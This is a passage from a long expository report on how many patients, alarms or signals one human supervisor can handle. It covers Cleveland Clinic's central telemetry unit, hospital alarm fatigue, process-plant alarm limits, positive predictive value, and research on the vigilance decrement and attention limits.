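The Cleveland Clinic's central monitoring unit has used the patient load at which technicians performed worst in the laboratory. Its technicians work in an off-site control room and watch non-critical patients in several hospitals. Medical Xpress (2016) reports that one technician monitors up to 48 patients, while lead technicians supervise rhythm interpretation and handle problems that need clinical attention. Daniel Cantillon, the unit's medical director, and colleagues published results from its first 13 months in the medical journal JAMA in 2016.

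Cleveland Clinic's own account of those results, *Centralized Cardiac Telemetry Monitoring Slashes Alarm Fatigue, Saves Lives*, says that the unit monitored 99,048 patients between March 2014 and April 2015 and sent 410,534 notifications to 61 nursing units. The emergency response team went to 3,243 patients, of whom 979 had shown a change in heart rate or rhythm within the preceding hour. The technicians detected the change and accurately notified staff in 772 of these cases, or 79 per cent. The clinic says the rate later rose to 84 per cent.

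For 105 patients, the technicians warned the emergency team directly. Of these patients, 27 went on to have a cardiopulmonary arrest, and staff resuscitated 25. Cantillon concludes that a patient the technicians call about has a one in four chance of an arrest, but this applies only to the 105 direct warnings among the 410,534 notifications. The clinic also compares the 93 per cent resuscitation rate with a national survival rate of about 24 per cent. But the national rate covers all arrests in hospital, including those nobody expected, and a resuscitated patient can still die later. With 27 patients, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the resuscitation rate runs from 76 to 99 per cent.

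The Cleveland results are compatible with the laboratory trial because the two measure different things. Segall and colleagues counted a report after 25 seconds as a failure. The Cleveland results cover changes up to an hour before the emergency team was activated, so a notification that took a minute could presumably still count as a success. A technician with 48 patients could therefore do well on the Cleveland measure while often missing the 20-second goal.

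A load of 48 may also be more manageable in the unit than it was in the laboratory. Lead technicians give a second opinion on doubtful rhythms and can deal with the ward while the first technician keeps watching. The technicians work away from ward distractions and can call an emergency team directly instead of searching for a nurse. The patients are not critically ill, and 48 is the maximum, so the average load may be considerably lower.

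Phone calls probably take up little of a technician's time. The unit sent about 4.1 notifications per patient. If patients spent an average of three days on the monitor, 48 of them would generate about 2.8 notifications an hour. At an assumed two minutes each, the calls would take less than 10 per cent of the technician's time. Even if patients stayed only one day, the share would be about 28 per cent, far below the 70 per cent ceiling on utilisation that planners use for robot operators. This estimate leaves out the time technicians spend on alarms that they dismiss without calling anyone. As in Cummings and Mitchell's aircraft experiment, the greater danger is likely to be that the technician doesn't notice a problem.

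### What the Cleveland results cannot show

The study compares the unit's first 13 months with the 13 months before. Cardiopulmonary arrests fell from 126 to 122, which could easily be chance. During the same period, doctors began using standard criteria to decide which patients needed telemetry, and the number of patients monitored each week fell by 15.5 per cent. The stable number of arrests gives some reassurance that the new criteria and the central unit together did no obvious harm, but it doesn't show the effect of either one alone.

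The study also did not compare different numbers of patients per technician. If each technician had watched 24 patients, the unit might have caught more than 79 per cent of the changes, or the same share at twice the cost. Cardiovascular Business lists other limitations: the study was not randomised, it did not use a crossover design (in which the same wards would have tried both arrangements in turn), and its results may not apply elsewhere.

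Arrest counts are a crude measure of a technician's performance because they also depend on how ill the patients are and how well the wards treat them, and many arrests happen regardless of who is watching. *Does your telemetry unit need a monitor watcher?* describes an older comparison on a 26-bed cardiac unit, which treated 1,185 patients during nine months with a nurse dedicated to watching the monitors and 1,198 during nine months without one. Most outcomes differed little. If the effect of having a dedicated watcher is hard to detect in patients' outcomes, the effect of giving each watcher 48 patients instead of 40 will be even harder to detect.

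### How much depends on the alarm

A newer simulation suggests that how quickly technicians recognise an alert depends greatly on its type. Sanghavi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Monitoring Technician Performance in High-Fidelity Simulations of Remote Patient Monitoring*, asked 12 technicians to watch 36 patients on three screens for an hour. The technicians recognised urgent alerts, which combined sound and a visual signal, in 9 seconds. They took 35 to 39 seconds to recognise two less urgent kinds of alert that also had sound, and 13 minutes to recognise advisory alerts, which were only visual.

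In thirteen minutes, at one second per display, the technicians could have checked all 36 patients more than 20 times. They may have seen some advisory alerts and given them low priority, or they may have concentrated on the alerts that made a sound. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the silent alerts were also the least urgent. A hospital that quotes 9 seconds as its technicians' response time should say that the figure applies only to urgent alerts with sound.

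Only 52 per cent of the technicians' responses were correct, although they did best on urgent alerts. Sanghavi and colleagues also calculated d′, which measures how well people tell real signals from everything else. Pure guessing gives a d′ of zero, and the technicians scored 0.477. If half the cases were real signals, someone with that score and no bias towards either answer would be right about 59 per cent of the time. The technicians also needed strong evidence before treating something as a signal, which leads to fewer false calls to nurses but more misses.

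The technicians rated their workload at 38 out of 100 before the session and 64 after it. Their performance did not change significantly over the hour, but many technicians work 12-hour shifts, and their attention may decline over that time. The study had 12 participants and tested only one patient load, so it cannot show whether they would have performed better with 24 patients. Virginia Tech Carilion, which runs the research programme, hopes to develop standards for telemetry monitoring and set realistic expectations of technicians.

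The Cleveland Clinic has since relied more on software to direct its technicians' attention. Cantillon's account in Cleveland Clinic's *Advanced technology and innovative staffing push the envelope in cardiac monitoring* describes about a dozen people looking after more than a thousand patients, or over 80 each. An algorithm picks out the few patients who may need a closer look, and a technician examines their charts, ECGs and vital signs before deciding whether to call the ward. This is closer to the work of a Waymo agent than to continuous watching. The number of patients per technician depends on how many the algorithm selects, and a patient it misses may get no human attention until a nurse notices the problem.

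Technicians who watch patients on live video to prevent falls have much smaller loads. *Attitudes Towards Remote Monitoring for Falls Prevention*, a review of studies in hospitals and aged care, reports 6 to 15 patients per technician. These figures also reflect staffing practices rather than tested limits. A smaller load makes sense, though, because a heart monitor can sound an alarm when the rhythm changes, while a video technician may have to recognise from a patient's movements that they are about to get out of bed.

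## How many alarms a person can answer

An alarm saves a technician from having to spot every problem on a screen, but each one takes time to answer, even when it is false. Hospital researchers usually count alarms per bed or patient per day, while engineers at process plants, such as refineries and chemical works, count alarms per operator per ten minutes. Process plants also have published limits on the number of alarms, which a hospital or robot fleet without its own limits might want to borrow.

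### Alarm counts in hospitals

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, an average of 187 per occupied bed per day. About 66 of the 77 beds were occupied, and the average over all 77 would be 160.

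Four nurse researchers then examined 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8 per cent of them false. These alarms were only about 3 per cent of the audible total, so this rate can't be assumed for all intensive care alarms. One patient, whose heart signal was faint in some of the ECG leads, produced 45 per cent of the 12,671 alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80 per cent of the other patients' alarms were false too.

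A true alarm may still need no response. Of 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, the researchers confirmed 502 as real. One patient's implanted device had ended 334 of those episodes. Of the other 168, only 12 lasted 30 seconds or more, the duration at which guidelines call for treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. The positive predictive value (the share of alarms that point to a relevant event) is therefore 13 per cent if any real arrhythmia counts, but only 0.3 per cent if the arrhythmia must also need treatment from staff.

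Alarm counts outside intensive care vary widely. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (Schondelmeyer, Daraiseh and colleagues, 2019) cites up to 152 alarms per patient per day for children in hospital, of which as few as 1 per cent are clinically important. *Telemetry monitor watchers reduce bedside nurses' exposure to alarms* (Palchaudhuri and colleagues, 2017) reports 5.1 alerts per patient per day from heart monitoring of adults on ordinary wards.

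In the hospital that Palchaudhuri and colleagues studied, two monitor watchers saw each alert before the patient's nurse did. They had 15 seconds to intercept an alert for a suspected lethal rhythm, 30 for an extremely fast or slow heartbeat and 60 for a loose lead or low battery. If they didn't intercept it, the system texted the nurse. The watchers intercepted 87 per cent of 20,775 alerts in two months, which left about 44 a day for the nurses. Those nurses cared for an average of 66 patients a day, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

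The watchers decided which alerts needed no action, so the 87 per cent reflects their judgement, which may have been wrong. None of the alerts for the most dangerous rhythms led to a call for the emergency team, which suggests that few of them were real emergencies. The watchers may still have dismissed less urgent problems that a nurse should have known about.

### Where the plant limits come from

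The best-known plant limits come from Publication 191, EEMUA's guide to alarm systems, which first appeared in 1999. Reising and Montgomery (2005), in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, reproduce its ratings:

| Alarms in ten minutes | In steady operation | After a major upset |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | Very likely to be acceptable | Should be manageable |
| 1 to 2 | Manageable | Should be manageable |
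| 2 to 5 | Possibly over-demanding | Should be manageable |
| 5 to 10 | Likely to be over-demanding | Should be manageable |
| 10 to 20 | Very likely to be unacceptable | Possibly hard to cope with |
| 20 to 100 | Very likely to be unacceptable | Hard to cope with |
| Over 100 | Very likely to be unacceptable | Definitely excessive |

The guide had no rating for 2 to 5 alarms in steady operation or for 10 to 20 after an upset, so Reising and Montgomery's team added the two ratings that begin with "possibly". The standard ISA-18.2 uses similar values. IChemE's *Lead process safety metrics*, which draws on the standard's 2016 edition, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood. The flood ends when the rate drops below five.

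EEMUA based its guide largely on a 1990s survey for HSE. According to Reising and Montgomery, plants in the survey averaged about five alarms per ten minutes, whereas *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms* (Atkinson, 2015) gives an industry average of two to four. Either way, a survey of how many alarms operators receive cannot establish how many they can handle, and the guide's limit of one per ten minutes was a target well below common practice.

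Atkinson describes how another measure from the same survey came to look more scientific than it was. Operators rate how useful each alarm is, and a formula turns the ratings into a score. The HSE report called the formula's weights "fairly arbitrary", but EEMUA's guide left out that caveat and added a target score. Atkinson asked trained operators to rate identical alarms in two simulator exercises. Their agreement was 0.18 and 0.20, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

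Reising, Downs and Bayn (2004) later provided better evidence for the limit after an upset. From videos of operators in simulator training, they estimated that an alarm takes about 49 seconds to handle. If alarms may take up at most 80 per cent of an operator's time, the operator can handle one every 61 seconds, or about ten in ten minutes. At the steady-state limit of one alarm per ten minutes, alarms take up only 8 per cent of the operator's time. That limit is far below what an operator could answer and leaves most of the time for running the plant.

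In experiments at Louisiana State University, people handled even more alarms. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* reports that students in a pipeline simulator responded as quickly to ten alarms in ten minutes as to one, but more slowly to twenty. Refinery operators and pipeline controllers were then tested at higher rates for an hour. They spent 19 seconds per alarm when 15 arrived every ten minutes and almost 26 seconds when 30 did. At the higher rate a queue formed, because 30 alarms took almost 13 minutes to answer. The experimenters consider the published limits conservative, but their participants had no other work to do.

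Plants often exceed the limits. Reising and Montgomery collected data from 37 operator consoles, which averaged 2.3 alarms per ten minutes. About a third stayed below one alarm per ten minutes, but almost two thirds had at least one ten-minute period with more than 100 alarms. The companies acknowledged that their better consoles were over-represented.

An average of 2.3 alarms per ten minutes is 331 a day. At an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in 1998, operators received 300 to 400 a day and routinely ignored them, according to HPOG. That load was ordinary for the industry, so a daily average would not have distinguished this control room from many others. During one incident, however, its operators received 8,500 alarms, at 12 a minute. A count of alarms in the worst ten minutes would have set the plant apart.

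Members of the industry group behind the console study criticised the limits as "devoid of context", because EEMUA did not state how large, complex or automated a plant it had assumed. EEMUA has since revised the guide three times, most recently in *Alarm Systems* (2024), the fourth edition. Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024) describes ISA-18.2 and the international standard IEC 62682:2023 as aligned with the guide. The ratings in the table date from 1999, so anyone setting a limit for a plant now should take it from the current edition.

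### Applying the plant limit to a nurse

One alarm per ten minutes is 144 a day, and a single intensive care bed produces 187. A nurse with two such beds would receive 374 a day, or 2.6 per ten minutes. That rate is classed as "possibly over-demanding" and is only slightly above the average for a refinery console. Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers*, an article from a control system supplier, gives an example target of under 288 a day and recommends action above 432, so the nurse's total would exceed the target but not reach the level for action.

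By plant standards, the nurse has a fairly normal alarm load, assuming that a hospital alarm takes as much work as a plant alarm. However, the two kinds of alarm differ in several ways.

A plant operator sits at the console where the alarms arrive and is normally the only person who answers them. In a hospital, several people may hear the same alarm. The five San Francisco units averaged 13 patients each, so at 187 alarms per patient a day, an alarm sounded in each unit every 35 seconds on average. A nurse responsible for two beds may hear many alarms meant for someone else, or assume that a colleague will answer.

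The time needed to answer an alarm also differs. A nurse at the bedside may see that the patient is moving and silence the alarm within seconds, but a nurse in another room has to leave one patient to check on the other. At 10 seconds each, the 374 alarms would take about an hour in 24. At the 49 seconds that Reising and colleagues estimated for plant operators, they would take about five hours, on top of washing, medication and other care.

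Perhaps the largest difference is how many alarms need a response. According to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a plant's operators should have a defined response to an alarm. At a San Francisco hospital, 4,361 audible alarms were for accelerated ventricular rhythm, for which guidelines recommend no treatment. The hospital had set these alarms to sound, although the manufacturer's default was a silent message. A plant that followed HSE's advice would not have configured them as alarms.

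The plant limit therefore doesn't work as a maximum for nurses, but hospitals can still use two ideas behind it. They can require a defined response for every audible alarm, and they can count alarms in ten-minute periods as well as per day. The limit fits the telemetry watchers better because, like plant operators, they sit at a console and answer alerts one by one. Their 341 alerts a day, shared between two people, come to 1.2 per person every ten minutes, which EEMUA would call manageable.

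### Why most alarms for rare events are false

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if the events it looks for are rare. Suppose one check in 1,000 coincides with a real event, and a monitor sounds in 99 per cent of those checks (its sensitivity) and stays silent in 95 per cent of the others (its specificity).

In 100,000 checks there are then 100 real events, and the monitor detects 99 of them. It also sounds in 5 per cent of the other 99,900 checks, which adds 4,995 false alarms. Only 99 of 5,094 alarms are real, or 1.9 per cent. In general, with sensitivity Se, specificity Sp and event frequency π,

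PPV = Se·π / [Se·π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π)].

Better sensitivity hardly helps, since even a monitor that caught all 100 events would have a positive predictive value of 2.0 per cent. Raising that monitor's specificity to 99 per cent would bring the value to 9 per cent, and raising it to 99.9 per cent would bring it to 50 per cent. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate per check has to be about as low as the frequency of the event.

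The formula also explains why positive predictive value rarely carries over from a test to daily work. If an experimenter stages an event in one check out of ten, the same monitor has a positive predictive value of 69 per cent. People who practise under these conditions learn to trust the alarms, then find at work that 98 per cent are false. The same holds for any warning about rare events, including a detector that flags a software agent's actions for approval.

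The number of false alarms also depends on how often the monitor checks. A monitor that checks once a minute makes 1,440 checks a day, and at 95 per cent specificity it gives about 72 false alarms per patient per day. Even a high specificity can therefore produce enough alarms to fill much of a shift.

### Answering some alarms and ignoring others

People who experience many false alarms often respond slowly or stop responding, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. If someone has no way to tell a true alarm from a false one, the best policy is to answer either all of them or none. Answering is worthwhile when

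p·V > (1 − p)·C,

where p is the positive predictive value, V is the harm that a response to a real event prevents and C is the cost of responding to a false alarm. At 1.9 per cent, V has to be about 50 times C. A cardiac arrest clearly passes that test against a walk down the corridor, so a nurse should answer every such alarm although nearly all are false.

In experiments, people tend to answer some alarms and ignore others. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) describes a study by Bliss and colleagues (1995) in which 25, 50 or 75 per cent of alarms were true. Most participants answered a larger share of alarms when a larger share were true, a habit called probability matching. Only about 10 per cent of participants answered all alarms when most were true, or none when most were false.

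Probability matching means answering alarms at the same rate as they are true. It makes people miss real events because, if they cannot tell true alarms from false ones, they ignore both at the same rate. If 75 per cent of alarms are true and a person answers 75 per cent of them, they miss a quarter of the real events. If 2 per cent are true, someone who matched exactly would miss 98 per cent of the real events.

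In a study of response speed by Getty and colleagues (1995), which Manzey and colleagues also review, participants mostly responded quickly when at least 39 per cent of alarms were true, but slowly when only 25 per cent were. The right point to stop answering depends on V and C, which differ between a laboratory game and a hospital, so the range between these two figures is not a fixed threshold.

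Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 participants and positive predictive values from 10 to 90 per cent. When half or fewer of the alarms were true and participants could not check them, most participants left many unanswered. They did this far less often when they could compare the alarm with other data, even if checking took more effort, although adding another task did affect the result. A designer who can't make alarms more accurate can therefore still improve responses by showing the evidence next to the alarm, if operators have time to look at it.

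Evidence from hospitals is less clear. Two earlier studies linked high alarm exposure to slower responses from nurses. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) found only a small effect in three Swedish emergency departments. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm high-severity alarms and 132 seconds to confirm low-severity ones. In the busier departments, an alarm sounded every 30 seconds on average. The researchers estimated that doubling that rate would add about one second to the median for high-severity alarms and 25 seconds for low-severity ones.

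The Swedish result fits the experiment with refinery operators, who kept up with important alarms by spending less time on the rest. It doesn't rule out alarm fatigue, because staff may already have been used to a high load, and they can confirm an alarm without examining the patient. Giving priority to important alarms protects patients as long as the monitor ranks them correctly. In San Francisco, the most urgent alarms, those for ventricular fibrillation, were also the most reliable. Of these, 32 per cent were false, compared with 95 per cent of alarms for accelerated ventricular rhythm.

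### The claim that unreliable aids are worse than none

Wickens and Dixon (2007) proposed a general threshold of about 70 per cent reliability, below which an automated aid tends to make people perform worse than they would without it. They scored 35 comparisons from 16 studies by whether the aid had significantly helped or harmed performance. A line fitted to these scores crossed zero at 70 per cent reliability, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 63 to 77.

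Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, a technical note for the US aviation regulator, repeated the analysis using effect sizes instead of statistical significance. They kept nine of the original studies and added three. Their regression line crossed zero at 65 per cent reliability, with a confidence interval from 39 to 72 per cent, so the result seems to support the claim only weakly. Reliability explained only 24 per cent of the variation in the effects.

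The threshold also depends on just two of the 12 studies, the only ones that found an aid made performance worse. Without them, the line would have no crossing point. The same research group ran both, with similar flight tasks, and participants used the aid for one of several tasks they had to do at once. An aid with 64 per cent reliability harmed performance in one of these studies, while an aid with 67 per cent reliability helped greatly in a visual search where participants had nothing else to do. How busy people are may matter at least as much as a few percentage points of reliability.

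Reliability is a poor measure for alarms because it counts every correct silence as a success. The monitor in the earlier example is right in 95 per cent of checks, well above the threshold, but 98 per cent of its alarms are false. A monitor that never sounded would be 99.9 per cent reliable. Rein and colleagues had the same problem with a program that warns air traffic controllers of aircraft conflicts. Its reliability was above 65 per cent when they counted all its correct silences and below 65 per cent when they counted none. They also found no significant link between positive predictive value and performance, so their data don't provide an alternative threshold.

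The comparison with "no aid" also doesn't suit every job. Participants in the studies had the same raw data as the aid, so they could do the task without it. A nurse in another room can't see the patient's heart trace and, without an alarm, would learn of a problem only on returning. Switching off a monitor because it falls below 70 per cent would remove the nurse's only warning.

People can make poor use of a reliable aid. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* tested an aid with a d′ of 3, which would classify about 93 per cent of cases correctly if it had no bias. People combined its advice with their own judgement much less efficiently than pairs of people combine their judgements. The kind of error an aid makes also matters. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* found that aids prone to misses hurt performance, and that a system with four false alarms for every miss improved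 both accuracy and performance on a second task. An engineer who reduces false alarms by accepting more misses may therefore worsen performance.

### Reducing alarms without missing events

Some alarms can be removed at almost no risk. One San Francisco patient had persistent atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that the staff already knew about, and a heart rate of 130 to 135 on a monitor with a limit of 130. The monitor produced more than 30,000 alarms for these two conditions, and the patient's alarms averaged 211 an hour over six days. Drew and colleagues suggest that a nurse could have raised the heart-rate limit to 150 and changed the rhythm alarm to a silent message.

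Delays can remove many more alarms. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, a study of a newborn unit in Kenya, recorded 565,413 alarms, of which 87 per cent lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have silenced all of these, but it would also have delayed every genuine alarm by half a minute. Whether such a delay is acceptable depends on the time budget. The medical criterion for one sign of reduced blood flow to the heart requires a change that lasts at least a minute. In one San Francisco unit, 91 per cent of alarms for this sign ended sooner, so a one-minute delay would have removed them without losing any that met the criterion.

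An alarm may stop quickly because someone responded to it. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* found that two thirds of the lower-priority oxygen alarms stopped without anyone silencing them. The stored data did not show whether the baby had recovered without help or a nurse had increased the oxygen. An analyst who counted all of these as nuisance alarms could set a delay that suppresses some useful alarms.

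Requiring two positive checks in a row is another way to make an alarm more selective. If errors in the two checks were independent, the example monitor's sensitivity would fall from 99 to 98 per cent, and its positive predictive value would rise from 2 to 28 per cent. In practice, errors often persist from one check to the next. Brushing one's teeth, for example, can make an ECG look like a dangerous arrhythmia for as long as the movement lasts. Drew and colleagues therefore recommend that monitors use all the available ECG leads, because one lead often stays clean while the others pick up the movement.

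Hospitals have also tried to change what staff do. Cleveland Clinic's *A bundled approach to reducing nuisance telemetry alarms* describes daily measures with a bedside checklist. Nurses also paused monitoring when a patient was disconnected for more than two minutes. The proportion of nuisance alarms was lower afterwards. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* measured responses in intensive care before and after nurses received a manual. The share of alarms they answered effectively, by checking the cause and acting on it, rose from 39 to 47 per cent. Staff still silenced, ignored or were slow to answer more than half the alarms.

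A hospital could see within days that a new setting reduces alarms, but it also needs to know whether the setting hides real emergencies, which are rare. During the month, six patients in the five San Francisco units had ventricular tachycardia that lasted long enough to need treatment. As in the telemetry trial, a hospital would need 59 cases without a miss to show with 95 per cent confidence that a new setting misses no more than 5 per cent of such patients. Collecting that many cases would take about ten months in all five units.

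Hospitals can shorten the wait by replaying stored monitor data through the new settings and checking whether the known emergencies still trigger an alarm. This tests only the monitor, so the hospital still has to time nurses at work to find out whether they answer the remaining alarms faster.

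## Limits of attention and of long watches

Alarms cover only anticipated problems, so supervisors must notice the rest unaided. Real failures are usually too rare for an organisation to measure quickly how well its staff do this, so people who set supervision rules often turn to laboratory findings. The most popular findings are that attention fades during a long watch, that people can follow about four moving objects at once, that one decision delays the next, that searchers miss rare targets, and that operators overlook failures in usually reliable automation.

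### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airmen who watched radar screens for submarines missed more of them as a patrol went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory and published the results in 1948. Royal Air Force observers spent two hours watching a clock hand that normally moved one step at a time, and they had to report the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and more gradually after that, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter of *Workload Transition*.

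Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, a decline in detecting rare signals as a watch goes on. The same chapter cites a 1974 review by Teichner, in which the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes and at least half of it came in the first 15. Mackworth recommended shifts of no more than 30 minutes for such work, but on Teichner's figures most of the decline has already happened by then.

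Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decrement, but urging observers to pay attention had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports these results. In later experiments, stronger signals made performance steadier, while more frequent routine events, such as the single steps of the clock hand, made it less steady.

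Adding displays has had opposite effects in different studies. When Jerison (1963) gave observers three displays, their performance declined from the first signal. Adams and colleagues used 6 to 36 signal sources for several hours and found little or no decline, but their observers missed many signals throughout. Performance that stays steady over a shift can therefore still be poor.

### Missed signals and withheld reports

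A watcher who reports fewer signals may have become worse at recognising them, or may want stronger evidence before reporting one. Psychologists measure the ability to recognise signals by d′, the measure used in the telemetry simulation. They use the term "criterion" for the amount of evidence a person wants before reporting a signal.

Suppose a watcher with a d′ of 2 reports 84 per cent of real signals and wrongly reports 16 per cent of harmless events. If the watcher becomes stricter but d′ stays at 2, those figures may drop to 69 and 7 per cent. If d′ instead drops to 1.5 and false reports stay at 16 per cent, the watcher also reports 69 per cent of real signals. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) points out that the detection rate alone cannot distinguish these cases. The distinction matters to an employer because a clearer display could help someone who no longer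 recognises the signals, while someone who has become too strict may need different expectations or penalties.

See and colleagues (1995) pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies and found that d′ declined in the vast majority. The average effect size, which is the decline relative to the statistical variation in each study, was 0.71. Among task types with at least five conditions, the average effect size ranged from 0.38 to 0.91.

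Thomson and colleagues later argued that much of this decline could be an artefact. Watchers in many experiments make almost no false reports, so when they become stricter about what they report, only their correct reports can fall, and the formula then gives a lower d′. To test this, they asked participants to pick out words for four-legged creatures. For one group, they included words for other creatures similar enough to the targets to provoke false reports. When they analysed only the responses to targets and these similar words, they found that participants had become stricter but d′ had not declined.

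Fraulini and colleagues disputed the argument, and the question remains open. In *Advances in vigilance research*, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) cite work by McCarley and colleagues (2026), who found changes in the criterion and in the rate of lapses and guesses, but not in sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate accept that measured losses of sensitivity can be artefacts, but do not think this justifies dismissing them in every task. In these experiments, the decline in signal detection over time is much more certain than its cause.

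### Depleted, bored or better informed

One explanation is that watching uses up limited mental resources faster than people can restore them. If so, performance should decline more steeply in harder tasks, and *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks* reports such a result. Participants had to press a key for most stimuli and hold back for a few. In the demanding version, they held back on 59 per cent of those few in the first block and 50 per cent in the fourth. In the easy version, the figure stayed at about 65 per cent.

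Others blame underload, arguing that the task is so dull that the mind wanders. Lupiáñez and colleagues describe two recent studies in which greater motivation and interest reduced both mind-wandering and the decline in performance, which is hard to explain if participants had run out of resources. But vigilance tasks take effort even when they are dull. People who do them rate them as more demanding than mental arithmetic, and their stress hormones rise.

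A third explanation is that watchers learn how rare the signals are. They expect too many at first, then reduce their reports to match what they see, much like the people who answered alarms only as often as the alarms were true. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supports this as a major cause of the stricter criterion.

The explanations lead to different remedies. A depleted watcher needs a shorter watch. Extra work might help a bored watcher, but it would exhaust a depleted one further. Lupiáñez and colleagues, like Klein and Feltmate, doubt that any single explanation is sufficient, so a control room would have to try the remedies on its own staff.

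### The dispute over working control rooms

Researchers disagree about whether the vigilance decrement matters outside the laboratory. *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement* states that it occurs in air traffic control, nuclear plants, video surveillance and baggage screening. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* adds that attention failures appear consistently in incident records. These records show that controllers have lapses. To show that lapses become more likely as a watch goes on, we would also need to know how many problems controllers caught at each stage.

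Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in a medical database but found only four that had examined it in real work. A brief wartime report described a decline after 30 minutes for radar operators looking for submarines and after 45 minutes for those looking for aircraft. A later study mixed simulated aircraft into the live displays of 16 radar operators and found no decline. Baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour detected as many simulated threats as those who stopped after 20 minutes, although performance declined over time when bags came quickly. In Norwegian breast screening, radiologists detected about 5 per cent fewer cancers by the hundredth case than in the first ten, while their false alarms fell by 19 per cent.

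Taylor-Phillips and colleagues then analysed mammograms from more than a million women in England, read by 360 experts. The share of women recalled for further tests fell from 4.66 per cent for the first woman after an expert's break to 3.24 per cent for the 200th, a span of over two hours' work for most experts. Mean reading time fell from 74 to 55 seconds over the same span. The experts gave fewer false alarms, and the rate of detected cancers did not change significantly.

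A small loss remains possible. The estimated odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five additional women, with a confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 women, this compounds to odds about 8 per cent lower, with an interval from about 21 per cent lower to 3 per cent higher. The data therefore rule out a collapse in performance but not a decline like the Norwegian one.

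Reading mammograms also differs from monitoring in a control room. A mammogram stays on the screen until the expert decides, and experts choose their own pace and breaks, whereas a robot drifting towards a kerb may be visibly in trouble for only a few seconds. The English results apply most directly to people who review stored images or approve proposed actions at their own pace, and are a good reason not to impose a 30-minute limit on them.

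The simulated sentry duty of Johnson and McMenemy (1989) is closer to continuous watching. Soldiers stood in a foxhole for three hours and fired at silhouettes that popped up. They became slower to detect the targets, and the experimenters recommended limiting sentry duty to an hour or less. In the hour-long telemetry simulation, by contrast, technicians' performance did not change significantly. A decline is plausible where signals are brief, unpredictable and easy to overlook, but nobody has shown that performance declines in every control room, let alone that the decline begins after 30 minutes.

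### Following several moving objects

An operator with several robots on a map has to divide attention between them. Pylyshyn and Storm (1988) devised the standard test of this ability. A participant sees perhaps ten identical dots, a few of which flash to mark them as targets. All the dots then move, and the participant has to track the targets. Early experiments suggested a fixed capacity of four targets.

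For each number of targets from one to eight, Alvarez and Franconeri (2007) looked for the highest speed at which participants could still track with a set accuracy. Their results, together with later work, replaced the fixed limit with a gradual trade-off between speed and the number of targets. *Object speed and distractor number affect performance but not attentional allocation* reports that people can track up to eight or nine slow objects, but perhaps only one very fast one.

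People also lose track of targets more easily when the targets are close to each other or to other dots, or are all in the same half of the visual field, according to *Design guidelines for animated data visualization based on perceptual capacity limits*. Researchers still dispute whether speed itself makes tracking harder or whether faster dots pass close to each other more often, causing people to confuse them. Tracking ability also varies between people, and those in jobs such as radar operation tend to track better, so even the figure of "about four" depends on both the person and the display.

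In control rooms, software usually does this tracking. Each robot has a label, so an operator who looks away can find it again, whereas a laboratory participant who confuses two identical dots has lost the target for good. The laboratory limit is therefore a poor guide to how many robots one person can supervise. It is more relevant to an operator who uses a camera to follow unlabelled pedestrians around a robot. That operator will probably be able to follow fewer pedestrians when they walk faster or closer together.

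### Two decisions at almost the same time

Even two easy decisions interfere with each other if they come close enough together. In the usual experiment, a participant hears a tone and presses one of two keys to classify it. A moment later, a picture appears that needs a different keypress. The shorter the interval between the tone and the picture, the slower the response to the picture. *Inter-Individual Differences in Executive Functions Predict Multitasking Performance* reports a delay of half a second or more. A car at 30 mph travels about 7 metres in half a second.

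The leading explanation is a bottleneck. People can perceive the second stimulus while they deal with the first, but they can choose only one response at a time. If the first choice ends at time t, the second stimulus appears at time s and perceiving it takes a, the second choice has to wait for

max(0, t − s − a).

For example, if t is 500 milliseconds and a is 150, a picture that appears after 50 milliseconds waits for 300, and one that appears after 350 doesn't wait at all. This roughly agrees with experimental results. *Multitasking*, a study of simulated driving, reports that in experiments the delay has largely gone once the stimuli are about 400 milliseconds apart.

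The effect is very robust in the laboratory, although its size varies between people. *Dual-Task Interference in a Simulated Driving Environment* notes that experimenters have mostly studied it with artificial tasks. Half a second matters when a control-room operator is braking a vehicle remotely, but it is negligible when each alarm takes two minutes to handle. A longer first decision should cause a longer wait, as in the robot queues, unless the operator interrupts that decision and later has the extra work of returning to it. The mechanism therefore carries over to control rooms better than the half-second figure does.

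### Why searchers miss rare targets

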